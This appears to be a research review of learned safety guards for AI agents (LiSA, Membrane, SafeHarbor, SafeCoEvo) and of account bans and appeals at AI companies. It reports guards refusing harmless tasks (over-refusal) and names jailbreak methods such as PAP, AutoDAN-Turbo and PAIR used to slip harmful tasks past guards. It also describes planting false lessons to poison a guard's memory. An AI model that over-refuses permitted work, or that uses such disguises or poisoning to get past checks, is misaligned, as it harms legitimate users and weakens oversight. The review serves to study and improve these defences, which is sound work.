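Two of the three benchmarks, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, test judgments about whether sharing a piece of personal information is appropriate in a given situation. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) built both in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, starting from older collections that contained only inappropriate cases. They changed some details of each case to create a matching one in which sharing was appropriate. The third benchmark, *AgentHarm* (2024), consists of harmful tasks that an agent carries out in several steps.

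On each simulated day the guard judged 50 or 60 cases, and LiSA received a report on every case the guard got wrong. Kim and colleagues then measured the guard's performance on cases it had never learned from. The privacy runs lasted ten days and the AgentHarm runs five, with five repetitions of each.

Kim and colleagues compared LiSA with three other kinds of memory. AGrail maintains a safety checklist, Synapse retrieves similar past cases with their corrected answers, and ReasoningBank writes broad rules but has no local rules or confidence threshold. They had to adapt Synapse and ReasoningBank, which were designed for other tasks.

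They also flipped the answer in a randomly chosen share of the reports to imitate unreliable users. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the guard's performance on cases it should allow and cases it should refuse. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | All reports correct | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
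| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Guard without a memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

These figures are averages over the three benchmarks, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard. When the reports were correct, LiSA also came first with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guard.

The local rules account for most of LiSA's lead over ReasoningBank when reports are correct. Removing them lowered the score to 0.931, while removing the confidence threshold lowered it only to 0.959, a drop well within the variation between runs. The local rules probably help more on the privacy benchmarks than they would elsewhere, because the cases in those benchmarks come in similar pairs with opposite answers.

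The threshold becomes important when reports are unreliable. With 20% of reports flipped, LiSA scored 0.854 without a threshold, 0.883 with a threshold on the plain percentage of supporting reports, and 0.917 with a threshold on the Beta score. The quality of the model that writes the rules also matters. When Flash-Lite wrote them instead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score with correct reports dropped from 0.962 to 0.915, a bigger drop than removing the local rules caused.

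Macro-F1 doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were false blocks. Harmful cases are also far more common in these tests than in ordinary use, where even a guard with a low false-block rate can make more false blocks than correct ones.

A later comparison, by a team that includes four of LiSA's developers, was less favourable to LiSA. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested it against the team's new method, also called VEPA, which turns reports into rules that a program can execute. On a mixture of three benchmarks, none of them from the original tests, LiSA scored 0.80, VEPA 0.86 and AGrail 0.78. With 10% of reports flipped, LiSA scored 0.76, slightly behind AGrail at 0.77. The team had an interest in showing that its new method was better, but the result suggests that LiSA's tolerance of bad reports depends on the setting.

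### Mistaken rules and rules that are too broad

The threshold should stop a broad rule that rests on one mistaken report from taking effect, unless unrelated reports inflate the rule's count. Kim and colleagues deliberately exempted local rules from the threshold because it would suppress the exceptions those rules exist to point out. One wrong report can therefore make a group look mixed. If each report has a 20% chance of being flipped, a group of five reports that should all agree will look mixed about two times in three. When only one of the five is wrong, the guard still has the four-to-one split to go on, which may explain why LiSA held up fairly well in the tests.

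If the company later finds out that a report was wrong, an operator can trace which rules came from it, because LiSA records the reports that led to each rule. But deleting the report would not remove a broad rule that came from it, because the nightly rebuild reuses the wording of existing broad rules instead of writing them again from the original reports. A full correction would also have to delete the rule and subtract the report from any merged counts, and Kim and colleagues describe no procedure for this.

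Local rules are a good remedy for overly broad blocks because they keep the useful part of a rule and mark where it stops applying. However, LiSA can only find that boundary if people report errors on both sides of it. Correct refusals generate no reports, so if staff report only false blocks, LiSA receives only reasons to allow. It then has no basis for a local rule until something harmful gets through and somebody reports it. Choi and colleagues' guard, Membrane, instead stores permitted conditions alongside blocked ones.

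LiSA's rules are in ordinary language, so nobody can check in advance whether two of them conflict. VEPA, by Nguyen and colleagues, describes each action in a fixed set of fields, such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data, so a program can search for an action that one rule would allow and another would refuse. VEPA also counts the evidence again from the beginning whenever a rule changes, so a broader version of a rule isn't credited with the narrower version's record. A language model still has to fill in some of the fields, though, and it can make mistakes.

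### How quickly the guard would notice drift

LiSA's evidence doesn't fade with time. A support from last year counts as much as one from this morning, which makes sense only if the rule's accuracy stays the same. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the basic Beta model makes exactly this assumption. If circumstances change, the contradictions have to outweigh the rule's whole history. At LiSA's settings, the numbers come out roughly as follows:

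| Supports before the change | Contradictions that take the rule out of use |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 47 | 26 |
| 170 | 114 |

The last two rows use the support counts of actual rules from the tests, although both of those rules recommended allowing an action. Suppose a rule against uploads to an outside storage provider has 47 supports when the company signs a contract with that provider. If staff report one in every 25 false blocks, the rule would block about 650 legitimate uploads before LiSA dropped it. LiSA would drop a newer rule with little evidence after one report, so it is slowest to drop the rules it has relied on most.

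Local rules might help sooner, because the first contrary report makes the group mixed. But they list details that distinguish the two kinds of case, and an upload forbidden before the contract may differ from one permitted after it only in date. If the case records omit the date, the guard would receive two contradictory recommendations, and many more reports would support the outdated one.

*Many Steps into One* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that store shortcuts for answering questions. Methods that scored shortcuts by adding and subtracting points usually failed to drop one that had become partly outdated. One such method, modelled on a system called ExpeL, had not retired the shortcut by the end of the test in 95.5% of 287 instances. LiSA's formula is different, but it also lets old successes outweigh recent failures.

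Jøsang and Ismail's original Beta system had a remedy, a forgetting factor that reduces the weight of older reports each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.95, a rule's history could never count for more than about 20 new reports, and around six contradictions in a row would disable even the rule with 170 supports.

Evidence can also lose weight as it ages. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools they use. Each rating loses half its weight every three days. If LiSA did the same, a rule with 170 supports would fall below the threshold after about 16 days without new reports. This seems too fast for a rule against a rare but serious harm, because the rule may attract no reports precisely when it is working.

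A stronger response is to delete contrary evidence at once. *CRAFT* (2026), a system for robots that learn from corrections, has an optional rule that does this. If someone judges an action unacceptable, the rule deletes earlier records that approved the same action in the same perceived circumstances. If LiSA used this rule, and approvals could also delete earlier records against an action, it would handle the storage contract quickly. But a single mistaken report could also remove a well-supported block.

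Dropping a rule also has a drawback, because the rule can't gain evidence from use once LiSA stops passing it to the guard. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, agents that avoided all poorly rated partners also stopped rating them, and the system then failed to identify most of the dishonest partners. An inactive rule in LiSA can recover only if new reports produce a similar rule that merges with it.

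The right answer to a case never changed during LiSA's tests, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations don't capture changing norms. Nguyen and colleagues varied the mix of risks over time, which is a different problem from a once-correct rule becoming wrong.

### Who reports mistakes and who doesn't

A report to LiSA works as an appeal that affects only later decisions. It may change the rules, but it doesn't release the action that the guard refused, so someone whose upload has to go out today still needs an override. The successful appeal in the Colombian cartoon case had the opposite effect, restoring one post but leaving the stored image in place.

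Kim and colleagues don't specify who may file a report. They expect some users to misunderstand a failure or present a preference as a safety concern, but their noise test covers only part of this problem. It starts with a real error by the guard and flips the reported answer, so the flipped report marks the guard's wrong decision as correct. The test never includes complaints about correct decisions, which a real company would have to handle when people object to a refusal because they wanted the action to go ahead.

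Even without deliberate poisoning, errors in user reports will probably push LiSA towards allowing too much. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users often praise a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Meanwhile, a customer whose data an agent has leaked may not know that the guard exists, let alone how to report its mistake. A company could reduce this bias by setting a higher threshold for rules that allow actions and counting repeated reports from one person only once. For serious risks, it could also require confirmation from somebody who doesn't benefit from the action.

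LiSA's tests assumed that users report every error, but most people may never report anything. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contained feedback, much of it vague. A guard that makes nine errors a day could collect five reports on the first day if users reported every error, but it would need about two weeks if they reported one in 25. Even then, the five reports might concern five different problems.

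Feedback looks more common when it includes rephrased requests. Liu and colleagues used this broader definition and found feedback in more than half of users' messages late in long conversations. A guard could treat a retry as a sign of a possible mistake, but a person with a harmful request will also try again. Refusals were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a guard's blocks are correct.

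People who don't report mistakes benefit from LiSA only when somebody else reports a similar case, which is least likely for those with unusual work. LiSA's operators could find more of these errors by checking a sample of decisions themselves. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a stronger model judges sampled interactions without seeing the guard's decision, and independent reviewers examine the disagreements and some of the agreements. Any errors they find lead to an investigation but never change the guard's policy automatically. If LiSA's operators added a similar check that included refused actions, they could find false blocks that nobody had reported and test new rules before they took effect.

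## Membrane, a guard that stores the permitted case beside the blocked one

LiSA can find where a rule stops applying only after people have reported both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed requests. Membrane, released in June 2026 by researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, is designed to record that limit from the start. Each entry in its memory, called a cell, describes a kind of request to block and a similar kind to allow. Membrane screens a task before the agent begins, so a false block stops the whole task, whereas Claude Code and Codex refuse individual actions.

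### Why a memory of attacks refuses harmless requests

If a guard's memory holds only attacks, everything the guard finds there is a reason to refuse. When a harmless request shares words or tools with an attack, the guard retrieves the description of that attack, and the memory contains nothing about how the two differ.

Choi and colleagues measured the effect by adding the parts of their guard one at a time. They used AgentHarm, which pairs each harmful task with a harmless one, and disguised the harmful tasks with six published attack methods.

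| What the guard's memory held | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 36.2% |
| Past requests with the guard's verdicts | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| General descriptions of attacks | 27.3% | 18.7% |
| The same, with fields for permitted cases but no paired examples | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| The same, with paired examples | 13.2% | 22.3% |

General descriptions of attacks roughly halved missed harm but nearly doubled false blocks. Learning from paired examples removed almost all of the extra false blocks and let through only slightly more harm. The plain record of past requests didn't increase false blocks, perhaps because it included harmless requests as well as attacks. The extra false blocks seem to come from generalising about attacks without also recording what to allow.

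Adding more attacks to a guard's memory can make it refuse more harmless tasks. Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026) added growing numbers of attacks to their own guard, *SafeHarbor*. The share of harmless tasks it refused fell to 8.0% at 1,000 attacks, then rose to 14.2% at 1,500, even though every rule in its memory comes with an exemption. The share of harmful tasks it refused hardly changed between those two points (88.6% and 89.2%).

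### What a cell contains

A Membrane cell has up to three parts. The first describes the attack's strategy, the action requested and the harm intended. The strategy is one of eight listed types, such as persuasion and role injection, or "other". The second gives the conditions for blocking and the similar requests to allow. The third, used only for agents, describes the type of action and states one condition that makes it safe.

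In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to find a doctoral student's website and send the student a personal email. The harmful version of the email insults the student's work and the harmless version praises it. Both versions need the same tools and the same personal details. Membrane wrote a single cell from the pair, shown here in simplified form:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
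| Strategy | Persuasion |
| Action requested | Using tools to gather and spread harmful personal information |
| Harm intended | Discouraging people through personal attacks |
| Block when | The request claims to be a research simulation and asks for hateful emails that use personal details |
| Allow when | The email compliments the work or offers encouragement |
| Type of action | Sending a personal email to a doctoral student |
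| Safe if | The request explicitly aims to compliment and encourage |

Membrane organises cells by strategy, so one cell can help the guard recognise the same trick in requests about different subjects. A badly written cell could therefore cause false blocks across many subjects.

The permitted side of this cell is rather narrow. An email asking the student for a copy of a paper contains neither insults nor praise, so the cell doesn't settle whether to allow it. Another cell covers requests, presented as academic research, for information about illegal ivory sales. Membrane copied that cell's permitted case, finding places to watch elephants legally, from the harmless half of the pair. A real ivory-trade researcher would ask something much closer to the blocked request, and might need a standing exemption based on who they are.

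### From a request to a decision

Membrane first converts the request and each cell into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scores each cell from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the request. It multiplies each score by the cell's weight, normally 1, and picks the 15 highest-ranked cells as candidates.

A language model then labels each candidate as "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply", and Membrane normally discards the last group. Under the model's instructions, a shared name, address or date isn't enough for a cell to apply. This should help when a harmless upload mentions the same client as an earlier leak. However, the check slows Membrane from 2.4 to 14.6 seconds per task on AgentHarm.

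Finally, the guard reads the request, the general safety policy and the remaining cells, and decides whether to allow the task. The cells are advice, so a match doesn't automatically lead to a refusal. If the request clearly meets a cell's safe-action condition, the guard is instructed to allow it even if other details look suspicious.

Membrane may cause false blocks by giving the guard the two most similar cells even when the relevance check rejects every candidate. A request unrelated to any stored attack then arrives with two descriptions of attacks attached. Passing no cells seems safer for harmless requests, though Choi and colleagues don't report testing it.

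### Creating, updating and deleting cells

Membrane learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. For each pair it needs a verdict on whether the guard let the harmful request through, refused the harmless one or got both right. A language model called the planner then chooses one of four operations:

- **Create** adds a cell when none of the retrieved cells covers the pattern.
- **Update** rewrites a cell that covers the pattern but needs better conditions. After a false block, this usually means broadening the permitted side.
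- **Delete** removes a cell that actively misled the guard.
- **Skip** changes nothing, because an existing cell is already adequate.

The planner's choice depends mainly on what the memory already covers, so a false block can lead to a new cell if no existing cell caused it. Even a correct decision can lead to one if the pattern is new.

Deletion corrects a mistake more completely in Membrane than in LiSA, where a rule can remain after the report it came from is deleted. Membrane's cells are independent, so deleting one leaves no general rule behind. Correction is also faster in Membrane, because it doesn't count how often a cell has been right and one bad case can be enough to remove the cell. LiSA's confidence scores make a well-supported rule harder to remove. For example, if a company signs a contract with a storage provider that a Membrane cell treats as untrusted, the first false block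 could lead to a correction.

The same speed makes deletion risky. A cell that has stopped many attacks could disappear after one false block, along with everything it recorded about the attack. An update is usually better if the blocking conditions are still right and only the permitted side is incomplete. Deletion makes more sense when the cell never described a real danger. The planner chooses between the two, and Choi and colleagues don't report how often it chooses correctly. An update overwrites the old text, so an operator needs a separate backup to reverse a bad one.

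A validator written in ordinary code, with no language model, checks each write before Membrane stores it. It rejects cells with missing fields, new cells that nearly duplicate an existing one, and additions that would take the memory beyond 200 cells. It can't check whether a well-formed cell is true. Once accepted, a cell takes effect immediately, whereas a broad rule in LiSA typically needs five supporting reports. Cells also have no expiry, so outdated ones could fill the memory and keep new ones out until the planner deletes a cell.

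### False blocks and missed harm

For the main comparison, Choi and colleagues gave Membrane 32 pairs to learn from, froze its memory and tested it on 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. Under the six attacks, it refused 7–14% of the harmless tasks. Two other guards with memories, AGrail and GuardAgent, refused 28–53%. TrustAgent and ShieldAgent, which follow fixed policies, refused 73–85% and 52–54% respectively. The averages below also include the original, undisguised harmful tasks.

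| Guard | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | 9.4% | 27.6% |
| AGrail | 30.0% | 39.8% |
| GuardAgent | 52.5% | 19.1% |
| ShieldAgent | 53.1% | 18.9% |
| TrustAgent | 79.1% | 5.3% |

Membrane did better than AGrail on both measures. Compared with the other three, it made far fewer false blocks but missed more harm. The difference was largest on difficult attacks. Membrane missed 53% of harmful tasks disguised with the PAP attack, 43% with AutoDAN-Turbo and 44% with PAIR, where GuardAgent missed 11%. For every 100 harmless and 100 harmful tasks of this last kind, choosing Membrane over GuardAgent would avoid about 45 false blocks but let through about 34 more harmful tasks. That would suit a company whose agents mostly draft emails, but perhaps not one whose agents can move money.

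The low rate of false blocks also depends on the model that Membrane protects. The main results are for Qwen3-8B. With four other models, Membrane refused between 11% and 48% of harmless tasks, and the rate was about 20% or higher in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and attack. A company can't assume the 7–14% figure will hold for its own agents.

Choi and colleagues also tested the guard on two outside collections of harmless requests that look harmful. On XSTest, it refused 16.0% of the harmless requests without the memory and 9.1% with it. Even with the memory, it refused 33.5% of the harmless requests in the harder OR-Bench-Hard, down from 56.9%. The guard refused almost exactly the same share of plainly harmful XSTest requests with and without the memory, so the improvement didn't come from general leniency.

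Training the memory on one attack method helped considerably against others. When Choi and colleagues tested it on the other methods, it kept 87–88% of its score on the method it had learned from. The score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones allowed.

### Learning during use, and learning the wrong thing

In another test, Membrane kept learning while it handled a stream of requests disguised with an attack it had never encountered, deciding each case before learning from it. The test used 12 such streams, six from AgentHarm and six from HarmBench, a collection of harmful chatbot requests. Membrane's overall score improved clearly in 11 of the 12, but false blocks also rose in 11. In the AgentHarm stream with PAP, missed harm fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Pairing limits the growth of false blocks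 but evidently doesn't prevent it.

Half the requests in these streams were harmful, a much larger share than in normal use. If 10 in 10,000 tasks were harmful, and only a tenth of the harmless ones resembled those in the test, the changes in the PAP stream would catch about 4 more harmful tasks and block about 119 more harmless ones. A company might accept this trade-off to prevent severe harms, but it should measure false blocks on its own traffic as the memory grows.

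Choi and colleagues also planted false lessons in the memory, which gives some idea of what ordinary mistakes would do. In this test, the false lessons mainly hurt people with legitimate requests. In one version, the attacker could influence what Membrane learned but couldn't write to the memory directly. When the attacker injected lessons labelling harmless requests as harmful, at a rate of 20%, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write cells directly raised them to 32.1%. Lessons labelling harmful requests as safe had much less effect, and missed harm never exceeded 2.5%, compared with 2.1% before the attack.

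The remedy was to give unvetted cells a weight of 0.1, so they ranked far below trusted cells. The planted cells then stopped reaching the guard, and refusals fell back to 10.8%. An operator could give new blocks the same low weight until somebody confirms them, although correct ones would also have little effect until then.

### Where the pairs and verdicts come from

Membrane's method needs a harmless counterpart for each attack and a reliable judgment of whether the guard decided correctly. Benchmarks supply both, but real users don't send requests in matched pairs. Someone who asks for an insulting email won't also ask for an encouraging one. After a false block, Membrane instead lacks the harmful counterpart it needs to show where blocking should begin.

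If a dataset has no harmless counterparts to its harmful requests, a language model can write them, as one did for HarmBench. Three of Membrane's developers checked 100 of these counterparts, and none was judged harmful by a majority. But the requests also looked harmless, averaging 1.23 on a five-point scale of apparent harmfulness. Such examples do little to prepare a guard for difficult cases, since the most useful counterparts are those it would be likely to refuse by mistake.

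The verdict may be easier to replace. In the live streams, a separate model judged the guard's decisions without access to the correct labels. Using the correct labels instead changed the final score by at most 1.6 points on HarmBench. But these benchmark cases had fairly clear answers. A reviewer model can't determine from the text of a request whether a storage address belongs to the user's company.

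*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor in which staff confirm each new type of failure and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training cases, half of them harmless. For a new category of harm, all the harmless cases concern the same topic as the harmful ones. If the harmful cases help people gamble, for instance, the harmless ones might discourage gambling. An update takes 16–24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

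Sangfor's system retrains the guard instead of storing cells, so nobody can delete a single bad lesson. Retraining on a small set of examples can also make a guard block requests well beyond the intended cases. When Choi and colleagues retrained a guard on the examples that Membrane would have stored, it refused 94.1% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, while Membrane refused 33.5%. Sangfor uses far more examples and may avoid this. However, its system updates only in response to two kinds of missed harm, so a false block doesn't trigger an update by itself.

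*Persona Guardrail* adds a useful separation of duties. The program that proposes a change to the guard can't alter the labels on the test cases or approve its own proposal. Developers also keep cases out of the final test if they are nearly identical to ones used to design the change. Membrane has no comparable stage, since a new cell takes effect once it passes the validator.

### Writing the exemptions in advance

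SafeHarbor writes exemptions before the guard goes into use, without waiting for a false block. A language model reads each harmful example together with the three most similar harmless ones from a public dataset, then writes a prohibition and a matching exemption. One pair of rules forbids impersonating people to cause distress but allows looking up public profiles and sending ordinary messages. When a new example resembles an existing rule closely enough, the model refines that rule instead of adding another.

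Requests that clearly look harmless skip the detailed check. For the rest, a language model checks whether the request violates the prohibition or falls under the exemption. With Qwen2.5-7B as the protected model, SafeHarbor refused 9.1% of harmless AgentHarm tasks and 89.2% of harmful ones. Without the exemptions, the figures were 25.0% and 94.3%. As in Membrane, recording what to allow prevented many false blocks while letting through fairly few additional harmful tasks. The result again depended on the protected model. With GPT-4o, SafeHarbor refused 25.0% of harmless tasks even with the exemptions in place.

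Exemptions written in advance protect the first person with a legitimate request, who would otherwise be wrongly blocked before the guard could learn. But a public dataset can't include private facts, such as which storage addresses a company owns, or later changes. SafeHarbor also revises its rules starting from harmful examples, so a complaint about a false block wouldn't trigger a revision. A practical guard probably needs both advance exemptions for common legitimate uses and a way to add others when users find one missing.

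### When the guard's own verdict may be wrong

A guard that learns from its own refusals can reinforce its mistakes. If it blocks an upload and records the block as proof that the upload was dangerous, the next guard to read the record has more reason to refuse. *SafeCoEvo*, from September 2026, addresses this in its instructions to the language model that writes its memory. The model must not assume that the guard was right because it intervened, or that it was too cautious because the task failed. It has to consider the user's request, what the user authorised, what the agent did and any feedback on the outcome.

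If later evidence shows that a blocked action was harmless and authorised, the model should record the conditions that make the action appropriate and must not record a way around the guard. For the storage upload, it could record that the agent may send test results to a bucket after confirming that the company owns it. This is safer than permanently exempting the address, because the agent would check again if the bucket changed owners.

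The instructions also require more evidence for broader changes. One verified case can justify a lesson in memory, but a single false block or missed harm isn't enough to change the policy for interpreting the guard's verdicts. Technical failures such as timeouts don't count as safety decisions, so the agent may learn to retry after them.

SafeCoEvo's tests didn't measure the effect of these instructions separately, and the system received the benchmark's official feedback after every task. On new tasks where attackers tried to manipulate the agent, learning from experience raised the completion rate from 2% to 86.5% and cut unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero. On new tasks that tested safety more generally, completion fell from 73% to 67% and unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23%. Even with reliable feedback, lessons that were useful in one setting may have made the agent less safe in another.

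## Account bans and restrictions at AI companies

Claude Code, Codex, LiSA and Membrane all assess individual actions or requests. AI companies also keep records on the people and organisations behind the requests, and can ban an account that collects enough flags. A ban is a learned block with an unusually wide scope, because it stops all use of the account, including harmless use. A mistaken ban therefore does far more harm than a refused upload, and the account holder can't get around it by rewording a command.

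### From a flag to a ban

According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic uses classifiers to check conversations. Each classifier is a version of Claude that looks for a particular kind of violation. Anthropic warns users if it believes their prompts break its rules. For developers who build products on its models, warnings depend on violations across the developer's whole account, so a company with thousands of customers could receive a warning because of a few of them. Repeated violations, a breach of the terms of service or creating an account from an unsupported location can lead to a ban, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

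In a report covering 2024, OpenAI said that an automated system tracked each account's violations and sent warnings, and that users who repeatedly broke the rules could lose access to one service or their whole account. Human reviewers typically decided whether each violation had occurred. Requiring several violations protects users from a reviewer's occasional mistake, but it does much less for someone whose ordinary work resembles abuse, because reviewers are likely to make the same mistake each time.

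OpenAI now distinguishes warnings, which leave access intact, from temporary suspensions and permanent closures. A suspension expires on its own, while a closure lasts unless an appeal succeeds. OpenAI can skip the earlier steps for serious offences. According to its *Our commitment to community safety*, the company aims to revoke access immediately after a bannable offence, and may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If the original decision was wrong, OpenAI has to correct it across all of those accounts and in anything it stored to recognise the person.

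The current help pages of Anthropic and OpenAI offer these ways to challenge a decision:

| Decision | How to challenge it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic warning | Email to the company |
| Anthropic ban | Form that appears after logging in to the banned account |
| Anthropic hold on an organisation | "Request a review" button on the login screen |
| OpenAI warning or closure | Link in the notification email, or a web form if the user can't open the email |
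| OpenAI temporary suspension | Link in the notification email |

Users can appeal a decision only if they know about it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states that the company "may notify" people of enforcement and its reasons, which doesn't promise notice in every case. Some restrictions are also hard to notice. For instance, if a company passes a request to a weaker model, a user who sees only a worse answer has little reason to suspect a false block. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

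Anthropic reduces the harm of a mistaken ban by letting banned users log in to export their data, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This seems a sensible default for any account ban, because users who lose future access may still have a claim to their past work.

### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals. The latest figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier ones from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

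| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither rate measures the share of bans that were mistaken. Using 0.37% as that share means assuming that the roughly 96.5% of bans nobody appealed were all correct, but some of those users may have missed the notice, given up or opened another account. The 10.6% figure covers only people who appealed, and they are probably innocent more often than the rest, since somebody who runs hundreds of fake accounts is unlikely to appeal each ban.

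The two rates still give a rough range. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, the total would be about 1.2 million. This range assumes that the reviewers were right, but they can uphold a mistaken ban or reinstate a real abuser. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, while the share of bans that users appealed hardly changed. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers more generous. The mix of bans may also have changed, because the total includes both bans for harmful use and bans for matters such as unsupported locations, where a user might easily prove a mistake. The published totals aren't detailed enough to tell which of these happened.

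Anthropic could get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans without waiting for appeals. If 20 out of 1,000 were wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, plus or minus one percentage point. That would mean roughly 228,000 mistaken bans in the first half of 2026, of which appeals had reversed fewer than one in five. To find the false-block rate, Anthropic would also need to know how many legitimate users it has.

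OpenAI publishes no comparable worldwide total. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government data requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but not the number of bans or appeals. OpenAI does publish counts of enforcement measures and complaints for the EU. However, its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and counts each measure separately when one piece of content leads to several. A reversal rate based on these counts would measure something quite different from Anthropic's. Google called its false positives rare when it apologised for one in November 2026, but the reports of its statement give no rate.

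### Google's mistaken suspension

On 28 November 2026, a developer who posts on X as Noah wrote that Google had disabled his account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding agent, and that the ban came during the identity check it required. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the notice suggested that a bot might have created the account and that somebody had used it with other accounts to break Google's rules. If Noah didn't resolve the suspension, Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027.

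Noah later explained that starting a trial after a long period of inactivity had triggered Google's fraud detection. That pattern might suggest a stolen account, but it also fits anyone who returns to an old account to try a new product. Google confirmed that its automated protections against hijacking and abuse had made a mistake, and said that the suspension was unrelated to AI use.

A disabled Google account can cut a person off from Gmail, Photos, Drive and every outside service they sign into with Google. Noah was using a secondary account, which probably limited the damage, and got it back within a day. But by then millions of people had seen the post and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind had publicly promised a fix, so the quick restoration is little evidence of how ordinary appeals go. In April, a user whom Google had suspended only from Antigravity complained in the forum thread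 *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026) that Google had promised a result within 72 hours but more than 90 had passed.

Google also said that it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity, then disables only the service they misused. This is a good limit, because breaking a coding tool's rules is weak evidence that somebody will abuse email. But it wouldn't have helped Noah, since the flag came from a system that protects the whole account.

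Restrictions can also spread from one service to another. Another developer, Ed Andersen, reported that Google froze the payments account after an attempt to pay for fried chicken with a phone. The freeze stopped Andersen's advertising income and suspended Andersen's YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Andersen argued that Google should block individual services when there is a problem.

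Google is expanding text-message verification so that more people can recover suspended accounts themselves. This could work well when the question is whether the real owner is using the account, because the user can supply the missing evidence without waiting for a reviewer. It is much less useful when the user is accused of misuse, since a phone number doesn't show what somebody did with the account. Fraudsters can also obtain phone numbers, so easier recovery will probably release some accounts that should stay blocked.

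### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended an unspecified number of accounts. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status log, shows that OpenAI began investigating login problems at 13:26 UTC and first mentioned incorrect suspensions at 15:19. OpenAI attributed the suspensions only to "an issue" and said it was also repairing the effects on subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reports that by 16:09 the incident was over, and affected users had regained access to their accounts and received an explanatory email.

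When many blocks share one cause, a correction should work as OpenAI's did. The company looked for the affected accounts itself and repaired the effects of the suspensions, so most users presumably didn't need to appeal.

A bulk correction can still miss people. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, Kanon0917, a computer science student, describes losing access to ChatGPT on the same day, with research notes and paper outlines locked in the account, and waiting for days without a reply. Kanon0917 blamed the same fault but said the ban came at 17:53 UTC, more than an hour and a half after the incident had officially ended. Either the fault lasted longer than OpenAI thought or the ban was a separate decision. After the forum post, a staff member took up the case and moved it to a private support ticket. OpenAI could make such cases easier to settle by telling users whether their suspension was part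 of a known incident.

### Security researchers and verified access

Security researchers do legitimate work that closely resembles abuse. A penetration tester attacks a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and may ask an AI model for the same code as a criminal. The request alone can't prove who is asking or whether the owner agreed. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated for "Cyber Abuse"*, a user who lost an account on this ground denied any malicious activity and asked OpenAI for a human review. A reviewer who has only the conversations might struggle to decide such a case.

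OpenAI and Anthropic both offer standing exemptions for cybersecurity work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later added tiers. The programme is now part of the Daybreak product line. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
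|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported weaknesses |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised attacks and vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid access | Similar defensive work to Daybreak Blue |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and development of attack tools |
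| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

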